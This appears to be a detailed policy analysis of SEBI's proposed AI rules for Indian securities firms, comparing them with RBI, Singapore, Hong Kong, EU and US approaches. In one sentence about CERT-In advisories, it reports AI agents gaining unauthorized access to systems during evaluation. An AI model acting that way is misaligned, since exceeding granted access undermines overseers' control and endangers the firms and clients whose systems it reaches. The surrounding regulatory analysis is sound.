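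SEBI told firms to install security updates immediately and test their systems for weaknesses, using AI tools where possible. Firms must also keep a list of their APIs and accept API connections only from approved sources. Their staff should investigate even low-priority security alerts. The two main exchanges had set up a shared centre to watch for attacks around the clock, and SEBI told eligible firms that had not yet joined it to speed up their plans to do so.

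The circular also shows how SEBI can reach software vendors indirectly. SEBI told exchanges and depositories to direct their approved vendors, which supply ready-made software to many brokers, to assess the new risks and add safeguards. One weakness in such software could expose hundreds of brokers at once, so fixing it at the vendor is much more efficient than asking each broker to find it. SEBI can reach these vendors because they need the exchanges' approval, but an AI company that rents its model directly to a broker may not need it.

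Two of SEBI's instructions are in tension. Firms must install updates immediately, but must also document, review and rigorously test every change, however minor. Testing matters because a badly installed update can lead to losses, as one did at Knight Capital in 2012. SEBI allows a temporary fix called virtual patching, which blocks known attacks before they reach the faulty software, but mentions it only for weaknesses that have no update yet. Firms could also use it while they test an update.

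Finsec Law Advisors sees the circular as largely a reminder of duties in SEBI's existing cybersecurity framework, while Malik sees it as closer to an operational mandate. Both are partly right. Most of the technical measures were not new, but SEBI issued them under its general powers and used "shall" for several of them, so a firm would be unwise to treat them as optional.

The newer element is a task force called cyber-suraksha.ai. SEBI asked it to study the risks from AI models, devise a common response, share information about threats, report serious incidents quickly and review the security of outside software providers. Its members include exchanges, large regulated firms and the registrars that keep companies' shareholder records. Small brokers and advisers do not appear to have their own seats, although they may have the weakest defences.

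National Stock Exchange head Ashish Kumar Chauhan raised a similar concern on 24 October 2026. He warned that weaknesses at individual brokers could affect the whole network and asked a brokers' association to form its own task force, according to IANS's *NSE CEO flags AI-driven cyberattack risks, asks to strengthen cybersecurity* (2026). He also offered workshops and advised brokers without technical staff to hire outside experts.

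In August SEBI opened one website for reporting cyber incidents and another for sharing security information, as Business Standard's *Sebi launches portals to strengthen cybersecurity incident reporting* (2026) describes. The second site carries warnings from CERT-In. One from October concerns AI agents that gained unauthorized access to systems during evaluation, and one from November describes growing AI-driven attacks on financial firms by a group called Crafty Falcon. The site also publishes lessons from practice exercises, including ones held in June and September 2026.

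A similar arrangement could work for faulty AI models. If one broker discovered that a popular model was misreading a new type of company filing, it could warn the others before they acted on the same mistake. The 2025 paper includes no channel for firms to warn each other. It would require each firm to report to SEBI and other authorities, which could take days to pass on a warning that other firms need within minutes.

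## Do the proposals reach general chatbots and unregistered advisers?

The 2025 paper would put duties only on firms that SEBI regulates, not on unregistered advisers or the companies behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT. SEBI can already punish unregistered advisers under older rules. It is unclear whether those rules also cover general chatbots, and there was no publicly known SEBI ruling on the question as of early December 2026.

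### What counts as investment advice

The main definition of investment advice is in SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Investment Advisers) Regulations, 2013* (2013). It covers advice given to a client, in any medium, about buying, selling or otherwise dealing in securities, or about a portfolio that contains them. Anyone in the business of giving such advice "for consideration" must register, and so must anyone who claims to be an investment adviser. Consideration means any economic benefit, including a non-cash one, that a person gets for the advice.

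The definition excludes advice in newspapers and other media widely available to the public, as well as "trading calls", which include any recommendation not tailored to a particular investor. But under SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Research Analysts) (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2024* (2024), paid recommendations on listed securities count as research services even when they go to the general public, and the provider needs to register as a research analyst.

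| What a paid service tells people | Example | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| A personal recommendation | "You retire next year, so sell half your bank shares" | Investment adviser |
| The same recommendation for everyone | "Buy this bank's shares below ₹500" | Research analyst |
| A general comment that names no product | "Bank shares often rise when interest rates fall" | None |

Some professionals are exempt from registering as investment advisers when advice is incidental to their main work. According to SEBI's FAQs, the exemption covers a broker that gives "basic advice" to its own broking clients, but the broker must still follow the general duties of an investment adviser. The hypothetical broker may therefore not need a separate registration for its fund recommender, but it would have to make sure each fund suited the client. It is debatable whether an app that studies a client's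 income and savings gives only basic advice.

### A registered adviser who uses a chatbot

This is the easiest of the three cases. Advisers have been solely responsible under their own rulebook for advice based on an AI tool's output since December 2024, two months before Regulation 16C took effect. This applies even if they only ask ChatGPT for ideas before a meeting.

The adviser must collect the client's age, income, goals, debts and existing investments, and have a reasonable basis for its recommendation. If it uses a tool to assess how much risk the client can take, the tool must be fit for that purpose. It must also keep, for at least five years, a signed and dated record of the reasons for its advice.

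An adviser must not disclose a client's confidential information without the client's permission, so pasting a client's name, income and debts into a public chatbot could break the rules even if the resulting advice is good.

The 2025 paper would add duties on testing, monitoring and audit to these.

### An unregistered app that sells AI stock tips

If an app charges ₹499 a month and sends all its users five "AI picks" every morning, its operator is providing research services and needs to register as an analyst. If the app also asks users about their income and goals and adjusts the picks to suit them, it is probably giving investment advice. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that India has no specific registration requirement for robo-advisers, so the general registration rule applies.

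Even if the app is free, its provider could still be receiving consideration. For research analysts, consideration can come indirectly and from someone other than the client, so a broker's referral fee for each new account could count.

Calling the tips education would not help an unregistered adviser either. Mondaq's *SEBI's new digital compliance rules* describes two orders in which SEBI treated courses containing buy and sell calls as investment advice, and held that a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only" was no excuse. In October 2025, SEBI barred Lifeinspire Knowledge Solutions from trading for giving investment advice without registration. According to NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of unregistered investment advisory activities* (2025), the ban lasts two years or until the company complies with another direction in the order, whichever is later.

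The 2025 paper would not require the app's operator to test its model or explain it to users, since those duties begin only when a firm comes under SEBI's supervision. This gap is less serious than it seems because SEBI can act against the app by showing that the operator sold recommendations without registration, which is much easier than proving that its model was badly tested. Finding the operator is harder, since they may use a false name or work from abroad.

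People who build tools only for their own use have no clients, so they don't need to register. The Free Press Journal's *AI can analyse your investments* describes Shubhodeep Pal, an executive at an aviation strategy firm, who used AI to build his own investing system and approves every trade it proposes. If he started selling the system's signals, he would be in the same position as the app's operator.

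### An investor who asks a general assistant

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose assistant that she is 34 and has ₹3 lakh to invest for ten years, and asks which three Indian shares to buy. The assistant names three and explains how they fit her plans. If a person had written this answer for a fee, it would clearly be investment advice.

The AI company could rely on the exclusion for media "widely available to the public". Anyone can use the assistant, but only this investor sees the answer. If public access to the medium were enough, any robo-adviser with an open website would also be exempt, which SEBI can hardly have intended. The exclusion makes more sense if the advice itself has to be public, as in a newspaper column. On that reading, the exclusion does not protect the AI company.

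The company has a better argument about payment. A subscriber pays for help with many tasks, from recipes to computer code, so it is doubtful that she pays "for" investment advice or that the company is in the business of giving it. The argument is even stronger if the user pays nothing. It would be much weaker if the company advertised the assistant as an investment adviser or took a commission from a fund the assistant recommended.

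The AI company probably does not have to register under the present wording, but a tribunal could disagree. The investor breaks no rule by asking or by buying the shares, but if she loses money, she has no registered adviser to complain about. In March 2026 Pandey told Business Today that responsibility for AI must rest with "the intermediaries or the person who is using it". Since this conversation involves no intermediary, responsibility would fall on the investor.

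### How many investors ask AI?

The most recent Indian figures come from a survey by HSBC and the polling company Ipsos, published in June 2026. Outlook Money's *Indian Investors Lead Global AI Adoption* reports that 86% of the 1,115 Indian investors surveyed used AI for their finances and investments, the highest share in ten markets. But only 15% named AI tools as the top influence on their decisions, compared with 31% who named financial professionals.

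The survey covered people with at least $100,000 to invest, according to Business Today's *AI makes 64% of affluent Indians more willing to take investment risks* (2026), so they were not typical investors. It also asked about AI in general, which can include more than chatbots. HSBC sells financial advice, so it has an interest in finding that people still want human advisers.

In an older survey with a broader sample, the World Economic Forum and its partners questioned more than 13,000 investors and non-investors in 13 countries in September 2024. In India, 58% said they would let an AI assistant manage their investments, according to Rediff's *Indian Investors Confident on Daily Needs, AI Use* (2025). That measures willingness, and people often don't do what they say they would. The Forum planned to release its 2026 data in December.

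Surveys elsewhere give very different figures. Fidelity International found that 23% of 1,000 British retail investors used generative AI to help with investment decisions, according to IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI*. The financial website Investing.com surveyed 938 American investors in April 2026 and found that 54% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, The Green Sheet's *Nearly two-thirds of retail investors now use AI to inform investment decisions* (2026) reports. Different samples and questions could explain much of this gap.

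None of these figures measures how many of India's roughly 149 million investors ask a chatbot which shares to buy. Even if only 5% did so once a year, that would be about 7.5 million people.

### Should SEBI regulate general assistants?

A general assistant is much like a library or a newspaper. The AI company does not promise to look after the investor's money, and it normally earns the same whether she buys shares or leaves her savings in the bank.

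The rules for advisers would also be a poor fit for a general chatbot. The company would have to set up an Indian subsidiary, check the identity of every user who wanted advice, assess each one's risk tolerance and keep a signed rationale for each recommendation. Stopping the assistant from discussing particular securities would probably be easier, but users would then lose useful help, such as an explanation of a fund's charges or a warning that a "guaranteed" return is probably a scam.

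Many of them would not go to a registered adviser instead. In a March 2026 speech published by SEBI, Pandey said the number of registered advisers had fallen since 2021 and that investors tended to prefer free recommendations. Some would turn to social media influencers, who may earn money from the products they promote.

The comparison with a newspaper has limits, though, because a chatbot can ask a user about her debts and change its recommendation when she answers. In a commentary on chatbots, Conventus Law says they can perform functions similar to those of firms regulated by SEBI. People also act on what AI recommends, as they did in the South Korean pension experiment.

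There is also a question of fair competition. Rohit Prakash, founder of the registered AI platform Genvest, told The Free Press Journal that generic tools cannot give meaningful guidance without understanding a user's finances. Prakash has a commercial interest in this claim, and a user who tells a general assistant about her finances may get much the same service as Genvest's customers, without any of the protections that Genvest has to provide.

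Requiring every general assistant to register would probably do more harm than good. SEBI could instead require registration when a company markets an assistant for choosing investments or earns money from what its users buy. This would cover the services most like a paid adviser and leave ordinary questions unregulated.

Assistants connected to a brokerage account need separate treatment because, when a broker provides the connection, SEBI can set conditions for the broker without having to regulate the AI company. Mint described a framework that lets Anthropic's Claude study a user's holdings and suggest shares to buy, and Zerodha's connection service also links accounts to assistants. Before setting conditions, SEBI would have to decide whether an assistant's suggestions count as advice. If they do, the broker may be breaking Regulation 16A's ban on associating with unregistered advisers.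 If they don't, the extent of the broker's responsibility for them is unclear.

Pandey said in February 2026 that regulators must "manage the boundary between regulated finance and unregulated digital spaces", according to Rediff. The 2025 paper does not explain how SEBI would do this for general chatbots.

### Influencers and advertisers

So far, SEBI has concentrated on people who give financial advice on social media, often called finfluencers. It tries to cut off their income and their access to advertising.

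Regulation 16A bars brokers from paying people who give unregistered advice. Law School Policy Review's *Platforms to Protectors* (2024) explains that SEBI amended three sets of regulations in August 2024, so the restriction also covers stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. For example, an influencer who was paid ₹300 for each new customer would have earned ₹6 lakh if 2,000 followers opened accounts with a broker. The broker can no longer pay this to an influencer who gives unregistered advice, but the influencer can still sell a private course or earn money from a platform's advertisements.

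SEBI also wants platforms to check who is advertising. A December note by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2024) lists measures for platforms, including automatic checks of an advertiser's registration and a badge for registered firms. SEBI has since set up an API that lets platforms confirm that a securities advertisement comes from a registered firm, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Misuse of Social Media Platform by Financial Influencers* (2026), a written answer to India's parliament dated 23 March.

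Registered firms must also display their name and registration number on their profiles and in their posts about securities. A fraudster can copy a genuine firm's number, so an automatic check is useful only if the platform also confirms that the account belongs to that firm. Checking advertisers doesn't cover ordinary posts, which are free to publish and can reach just as many people.

### What Project SUDARSAN's count means

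SEBI built Project SUDARSAN, an AI system that scans public social media posts for unregistered advice. Pandey said in early March 2026 that it could track violations in audio, video and several languages, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sudarshan AI Tool Enabled SEBI To Remove 1.2 Lakh Misleading Finfluencer Posts* (2026). SEBI said in its annual report that the system had identified over 20,000 instances of fraudulent content since starting in November 2025.

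That figure suggests that SEBI can now find large numbers of suspicious posts much faster than a team of people could. It does not show how often the system is right. If staff rechecked 500 of the flagged posts and found that 50 were lawful, about 2,000 of the 20,000 would be mistakes, perhaps including posts by teachers explaining how shares work. Exchange4media's *SEBI takes down 1.2 lakh misleading finfluencer posts, steps up AI surveillance* reports that Pandey has acknowledged that financial education and free expression are fundamental rights, so wrongly flagging such posts does real harm.

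The count also doesn't show how many fraudulent posts the system missed. If the other 18,000 posts were fraudulent and there were 25,000 fraudulent posts in all, the system found 72% of them. If there were 100,000, it found 18%. A higher count next year could mean that the system had improved or that there was more fraud.

The count also doesn't measure how much money investors avoided losing. One video seen a million times before SEBI finds it may have done more harm than 1,000 copies of a post that nobody read. The Ministry of Finance told parliament that SEBI had no data on how much investors lost to people impersonating registered firms. SEBI could learn more by publishing how many people saw each post before its removal, and by having staff check random samples of flagged and unflagged posts.

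It is unclear how much SEBI was using the system in March 2026. Three weeks after Pandey described it, the ministry said in its answer that SEBI was "currently not using any AI tools" to track misleading securities content across digital platforms. The system might have been in a trial, or the answer might have been wrong, but no public explanation of the contradiction had emerged by early December 2026.

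The ministry separately reported that SEBI had referred 133,000 items to social media platforms by 28 February 2026. SUDARSAN cannot have found most of these, because platforms had already taken down more than 70,000 posts and accounts by late 2024, a year before it started. Platforms also may not have removed every item SEBI referred.

SUDARSAN would not detect bad advice from general chatbots, however accurate it became, because it scans public posts and chatbots answer in private conversations. If a popular model began recommending a worthless share to thousands of people, SEBI might notice only when the share's price moved or when users posted the answers online.

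## How do the proposals compare with other regulators' rules?

SEBI's 2025 paper would require more record-keeping and reporting than most comparable rules, but it contains little about AI systems that act on their own. It is also starting to look dated, because India's central bank and Singapore have since issued final guidance, and Hong Kong has announced plans for rules on AI agents.

India has no general AI law. The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 favoured relying on existing laws and sector regulators for now, so SEBI and the central bank are each writing their own rules.

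### The central bank's guidance for lenders

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued its final guidance on managing the risks of models on 3 December 2026. The guidance covers banks, other lenders and credit bureaus, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The RBI had asked for comments on a draft just over five months earlier, on 24 June (RBI, 2026).

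RBI's guidance on model risk applies to all statistical and financial models, whether or not they use AI. The June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), gave the example of a spreadsheet that calculates a loan's interest rate. The final version excludes systems that follow fixed rules and use no statistical, economic or financial theory, Mint reported. Lenders must still manage the risks of any such system their business depends on. SEBI could borrow this wording to settle whether its own guidelines cover fixed-rule programs.

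Each lender keeps an inventory of its models. In the draft, the RBI wanted each entry to name the model's owners and the people who built, checked and approved it, and to show which other models feed into it or depend on it. If a bank finds an error in its model of customers' incomes, for example, the inventory should show that the loan-pricing model uses the same figures. The final guidance covers only models in use and retired ones, so a bank does not have to list models it is still developing.

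The lender also sorts its models into risk classes. The draft based these on how much a model matters to the business and its customers, and how hard it is to understand. For AI models, lenders would also consider how much they rely on the model and how autonomous it is.

The RBI warned lenders not to let a low score on one factor cancel out a high score on another. Suppose a bank rates its models from 1 to 5 on importance and complexity, and a simple formula that prices every home loan scores 5 for importance and 1 for complexity. Its average of 3 suggests medium risk, even though an error would affect every borrower. Using the higher score instead would avoid this, but it would put many more models in the top classes, leaving the bank's checkers less time for each. If the scores were evenly spread and unrelated, 64% of models would rate 4 or 5 by the higher score, compared with 24% by the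 average. The RBI refused requests to prescribe a method and left the choice to lenders.

The board must approve the lender's policy on model risk and any major change to it. Kumari reports that a senior management committee approves individual high-risk models, while EconoTimes reports that the board's risk committee does. Kumari's account is more likely to reflect the final text, because EconoTimes names the same committee as the June draft and uses the draft's name for the policy.

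People who did not build the model have to validate it, which means checking that its data, assumptions and results are good enough for its intended use. In exceptional circumstances, a lender may start using a model before validation if it adds controls and gets approval. This could help a lender respond quickly to a new type of fraud, but a lender that decides for itself what is exceptional could easily start using the exception routinely.

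The RBI described its text as guidance and set no deadline, letting each lender decide when to adopt it. A bank that does nothing for a year will therefore be hard to fault on timing alone, but the RBI holds it accountable for its models' results in the meantime. In August 2026 the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers that blaming the model "can never be an acceptable answer", according to ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026).

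### Which of SEBI's gaps the guidance fills

The most useful addition is the set of alternative tests for models that a firm rents and cannot inspect. A lender can compare a model's outputs with benchmarks, check whether the outputs stay stable, or use back-testing, which compares the model's past predictions with what happened. For example, if a model predicted that 200 of 5,000 borrowers would default and 310 did, the lender could tell without seeing the code that the model underestimates the risk.

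Back-testing would be less useful to a broker whose AI recommends funds, because it can take years to learn whether a fund suited a client. The broker would have to rely more on benchmarks and stability checks.

The RBI's approach to AI answers that vary is also more realistic. SEBI wants outcomes to be "repeatable", but many rented language models cannot repeat an answer word for word. In its draft, the RBI asked lenders to prevent "excessive or unexplained variation" and manage the rest, for example with confidence scores. A bank would still have to decide how much variation is excessive, but it could accept two differently worded messages that give the same advice.

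The RBI set extra safeguards, including human oversight and output checks, for models that generate content or can use other software and take actions. SEBI's five principles contain no separate duties for such models. The RBI also expects lenders to have kill switches and to stop employees from blindly accepting AI recommendations. It did not set a uniform standard for either, so one bank could comply by having a reviewer read every decision and another by checking a sample each month.

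Two protections in the RBI's June draft would matter to ordinary customers. Lenders would tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system and explain its limitations, and would let them switch to a person on request. SEBI proposed the notice but not the right to reach a person. The RBI changed its draft considerably between June and December, and it is not clear from the published accounts whether either protection survived in that form.

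Copying the RBI would not solve all of SEBI's problems. The RBI's guidance contains no test for when a model is unfair, and it does little about many lenders relying on the same model. Malhotra warned in August that reliance on a few models or vendors could cause herding, but in the draft the RBI only asked each lender to consider its own dependence on them.

### A financial group under both regulators

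Many Indian banks own a broker or a mutual fund company. Suppose a bank and its broking subsidiary rent the same language model, the bank to answer questions about loans and the broker to recommend funds. The bank follows the RBI's guidance. The broker is already solely responsible for the tool under Regulation 16C, and would also have to meet the duties in SEBI's 2025 paper if SEBI adopted them unchanged.

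The group could share some of the work. The RBI's draft required validators to be independent of a model's development, ownership and use. SEBI requires only that auditors had no role in development. A team that met the RBI's test would therefore also meet SEBI's. The reverse isn't true, because under SEBI's wording the broker's sales staff could audit a recommender they use every day.

The team would still have to test each use separately, because good answers about loan repayments don't show that the model can match a fund to a client's needs. The RBI also tells lenders to approve models case by case.

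The bank could set its own record-keeping period, perhaps three years for a low-risk tool, while the broker would have to keep inputs and outputs for at least five years. The broker would also have to send SEBI its accuracy results and audit findings. The RBI's draft has no equivalent routine report, although bank supervisors can ask for information during inspections.

The worst mismatch would arise if the AI company refused to reveal how it trained the model. The bank could use alternative tests and go ahead, but the broker, using the same model and perhaps the same test results, would fall short of SEBI's documentation duty. SEBI could fix this by accepting validation done to the RBI's standard, as long as it covered the broker's own use.

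The RBI has set a precedent for this kind of recognition. It lets foreign banks rely on their group's central policies if those policies are at least as strict as the RBI's guidance, but still holds managers in India accountable. The same approach would suit an Indian group with two domestic regulators.

The RBI and SEBI could also each leave some complaints to the other. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about a fixed deposit might get a recommendation for a mutual fund instead. The RBI expects lenders to handle complaints about models that deal with consumers, and SEBI has its own complaints system for securities. The two regulators should agree on which one takes such a case, because the customer will not know where to complain.

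### What SEBI took from IOSCO

SEBI's principles differ from the RBI's partly because SEBI started from a different text, the six measures that IOSCO published in 2021. SEBI reproduced them in its paper, so readers can compare them with SEBI's own clauses.

| IOSCO measure | SEBI's clauses | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Senior managers oversee AI and approve its launch | 5.1(d) | No approval step |
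| 2. Firms test AI away from the live market and keep monitoring it | 5.3(a), (b) | Tests need not cover legal compliance |
| 3. Skilled staff; compliance and risk teams can challenge AI | 5.1(a), (b) | No check of a vendor's expertise |
| 4. Firms oversee vendors under a clear contract | 5.1(e) | Vendor's service counts as the firm's own |
| 5. Clients and regulators get information about AI | 5.2(a)–(c), 5.1(f), (h) | SEBI lists what to disclose |
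| 6. Data is good and broad enough to prevent bias | 5.4(b), (c) | SEBI adds a ban on favouring any group |

Under IOSCO's second measure, firms would test both whether an AI system behaves as expected and whether it complies with regulations. SEBI moved compliance to a separate clause, 5.1(m), which states that models should comply with the law but includes no testing requirement. A broker could therefore test how its fund recommender performs in a market crash without checking whether it follows the suitability rule.

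The IOSCO text also helps explain SEBI's inconsistent use of "shall" and "should". IOSCO addressed its measures to regulators and worded some more strongly than others. It said regulators "should require" firms to test models, employ skilled staff and oversee vendors, but "should consider requiring" senior management responsibility, disclosure to clients and controls on data quality.

SEBI had to turn IOSCO's recommendations into instructions to firms. In the vendor clause, "should require firms to understand their reliance" became "shall understand", but a later sentence that already began "firms should have" kept its "should". This is probably why SEBI made understanding a vendor compulsory but having a contract with it apparently optional. SEBI did not convert the testing measure in the same way, so a recommendation that was among IOSCO's firmest is now among SEBI's softest. SEBI could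 correct this in the final guidelines by deciding afresh whether each duty needs "shall" or "should".

IOSCO wrote the six measures for firms that serve clients or manage money, but SEBI also applied them to stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. Most of the measures transfer easily, but none of them reflects the risk that an exchange's failure can stop the whole market.

SEBI also added duties that are not in the measures, including fallback plans, detailed logs, independent audits, shadow testing and the five-year minimum for records. Its clause on cultural backgrounds and values may draw partly on NITI Aayog's seven principles, which include reinforcing "positive human values".

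In March 2025, three months before SEBI's paper, IOSCO published a consultation report, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, which covered generative AI. It grouped the main risks under malicious use, problems with models and data, dependence on a few providers, and the way people interact with AI. SEBI's paper summarises IOSCO's work only up to 2021, although its annex covers several of the same risks.

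In June 2026, Pandey said SEBI would work IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit into its strategy. The toolkit may affect how SEBI checks compliance more than how the guidelines are worded. Supervisory toolkits normally help a regulator's staff decide what to ask firms and what evidence to collect. If this one does the same, it could help most with the vaguer duties, because firms would learn what "adequate" testing means from the questions inspectors ask. SEBI would then do well to publish those questions, so that small firms can find out without waiting for an inspection.

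### The same questions in four other places

| Rules | Legal force | Who is responsible at the top | What clients are told | Outside vendors' models | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBI's 2025 paper | Proposal | A senior manager | Purpose, risks, limits, accuracy, data quality | Firm responsible | No separate duties |
| Singapore | Guidelines, in force from October 2027 | Board and senior management | Transparency expected by October 2028 | Firm accountable; should consider limiting, suspending or replacing if too risky | Covered; more guidance under discussion in 2027 |
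| Hong Kong | Circular, in force since November 2024 | Senior management | That they are dealing with AI, which may be wrong | Covered | More guidance planned |
| European Union | Binding law | Firm's management body | That they are dealing with AI | Required contract terms; direct oversight of critical providers | No separate category |
| United States | Existing securities law | Ordinary supervision duties | No general AI notice | Ordinary supervision duties | No separate category |

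SEBI's proposed disclosures are the most detailed in the table. The other rules are mostly about telling people that they are dealing with a machine, whereas SEBI also wants firms to publish accuracy figures and describe their data.

### Singapore: phases and small uses

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks, insurers and securities firms, issued its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. It had opened its consultation on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

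The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, although breaching them is not in itself an offence. SEBI could take the same position on its "should" clauses, so that firms would know what might happen if they ignored one.

MAS also gave firms until 7 October 2027 to set clear responsibilities, list their AI tools and establish a way to assess risks. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, human oversight, staff skills and outside vendors, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The order is sensible because a firm cannot test all its AI tools until it knows which ones it has. In March 2026, before the guidelines were final, MAS published a handbook with case studies, developed by a group of 24 financial firms. SEBI's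 2025 paper has no timetable or examples.

MAS asks only for basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, for AI uses where poor performance is unlikely to do serious harm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives proofreading emails and summarizing internal meetings as examples of such uses.

SEBI's lighter tier would require much more for the same uses. It keeps the whole testing principle, so a two-person advisory firm that used a chatbot to correct its spelling would, on a literal reading, have to run a shadow test first and store every draft for five years. Few firms would do this, and if firms routinely ignored the rule for minor uses, SEBI would find it harder to enforce for major ones. SEBI could add a third, minimal tier for tools whose mistakes would cause no real harm.

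MAS and SEBI both hold a firm accountable for the AI it gets from vendors, but MAS goes further on what to do when a vendor will not cooperate. According to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the firm should get enough assurance that the AI suits its purpose, and add other controls if it cannot. If the remaining risk is more than the firm will accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

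The Singapore guidelines and SEBI's paper both let each firm set its own limit on risk. This is a weakness, because a firm with a high tolerance may keep using a vendor that a cautious firm would drop.

### Hong Kong: advice first, then agents

The 12 November 2024 circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) covers only generative language models and took effect immediately because it explains how firms should meet existing duties, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). SEBI could have issued a similar circular after Regulation 16C came into force, while it worked on the broader guidelines.

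The circular has four core principles. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* explains that the first makes senior managers responsible for an AI system throughout its life, including for having qualified people oversee the purchase of an outside model. The others cover model risk, cybersecurity and data, and outside providers.

The SFC treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk uses. For these, a person should check the facts in a model's output before it reaches the client. This is more precise than anything SEBI has published on human review, because it specifies what the reviewer should check and when. It is also expensive, since the hypothetical broker whose app makes 600 recommendations an hour would need a large team of reviewers to comply.

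The SFC's licensing rules also require firms to notify it of high-risk uses (Mayer Brown, 2026), so it can find out about a new advice tool when a firm adopts it. Brokers report for SEBI's inventory every quarter, so SEBI might first learn of a tool after clients have used it for weeks.

The 2024 circular was still current in mid-2026, when the SFC repeated the circular's message in new guidance on cyberattacks. But the SFC now thinks checking every output will not work for AI agents. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, said on 2 November 2026 that human review of every intermediate step was unrealistic, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). She also warned that agents can build one error on another.

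A simple calculation supports both points. If an agent takes 12 steps to handle a client's request and has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes about 89% of requests without a mistake (0.99¹²). For 1,000 requests, a firm would need 12,000 reviews to check every step. Checking only the final results would take 1,000 reviews, but the reviewer might not notice that the agent had read the wrong client's file at step two.

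Leung suggested giving agents more freedom first in low-impact work that a firm can reverse, such as back-office processing and monitoring. Advice, portfolio decisions and trading would need stricter safeguards, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026), a Chinese news report. This resembles SEBI's two tiers, but usefully adds the question of whether a firm can undo the action. An agent that wrongly flags an account for an employee to look at does little harm, but if it wrongly sells a client's shares, the firm may be unable to buy them back at the same price.

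The SFC surveyed 20 large financial firms in July and August 2026 and found that 30% already used agents and 25% were piloting them. If the percentages refer to those 20 firms, six used agents and five were piloting them. The survey shows that large firms are moving quickly, but it did not cover small brokers.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, replaced its 2019 AI principles with nine new ones in October 2026. It also plans a discussion paper on a register of important AI agents and on effective ways to intervene when one goes wrong, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. Such a register would help SEBI because its 2019 reporting form predates today's agents and has no separate question about what a tool can do without approval.

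### The European Union: binding law and direct oversight

The EU relies much more on binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which in finance include judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Investment advice is not on that list, so those duties do not apply to robo-advisers. A rule scheduled to apply from August 2026 would still require them to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

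EU securities law applies when firms use AI. In a May 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority reminded firms that they must act in clients' best interests whether a person or an AI tool makes the decision. It also expected a firm's management body to understand how the firm uses AI.

The EU has the most extensive rules on outside technology providers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025, sets out what their contracts with these providers must contain. It also lets European supervisors oversee providers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

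This law suggests a way for SEBI to deal with companies based abroad. If a critical provider is based outside the EU, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated as critical, which gives supervisors a local company to deal with. A similar condition might work in India because its market is large, but SEBI would probably need new legal powers, and a provider that earned little from Indian brokers might leave instead.

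### The United States: a withdrawn rule on conflicts of interest

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology to influence investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it.

Firms objected that the SEC proposal's definition of technology was so broad it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The RBI dealt with much the same problem when it narrowed its definition of a model. The SEC withdrew its proposal in June 2025, eight days before SEBI published its paper.

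American brokers and advisers owe their clients the usual duties when they use AI, and the SEC can punish false claims about its use. In March 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. Such claims are much easier to prove than bad testing, since the SEC only has to compare a firm's advertising with its software.

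The withdrawn proposal deals with the risk that an AI tool will put a broker's income ahead of clients' interests. SEBI's five principles leave this risk out. If a broker earns ₹1,000 when a client puts ₹1 lakh into fund A and ₹200 when she puts it into fund B, a recommender that learns to maximize the broker's income will favour fund A for everyone, even when fund B would suit them better. It would still pass SEBI's fairness principle, which compares groups of clients, because every group gets the same recommendation.

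SEBI's older guidelines on conflicts of interest would still apply to the broker, but they do not require it to check a model for conflicts. A narrow rule could require this without repeating the SEC's mistake over definitions. The broker could run the recommender twice on the same clients, once with the real commissions and once with all commissions set equal, and explain any difference in the recommended funds.
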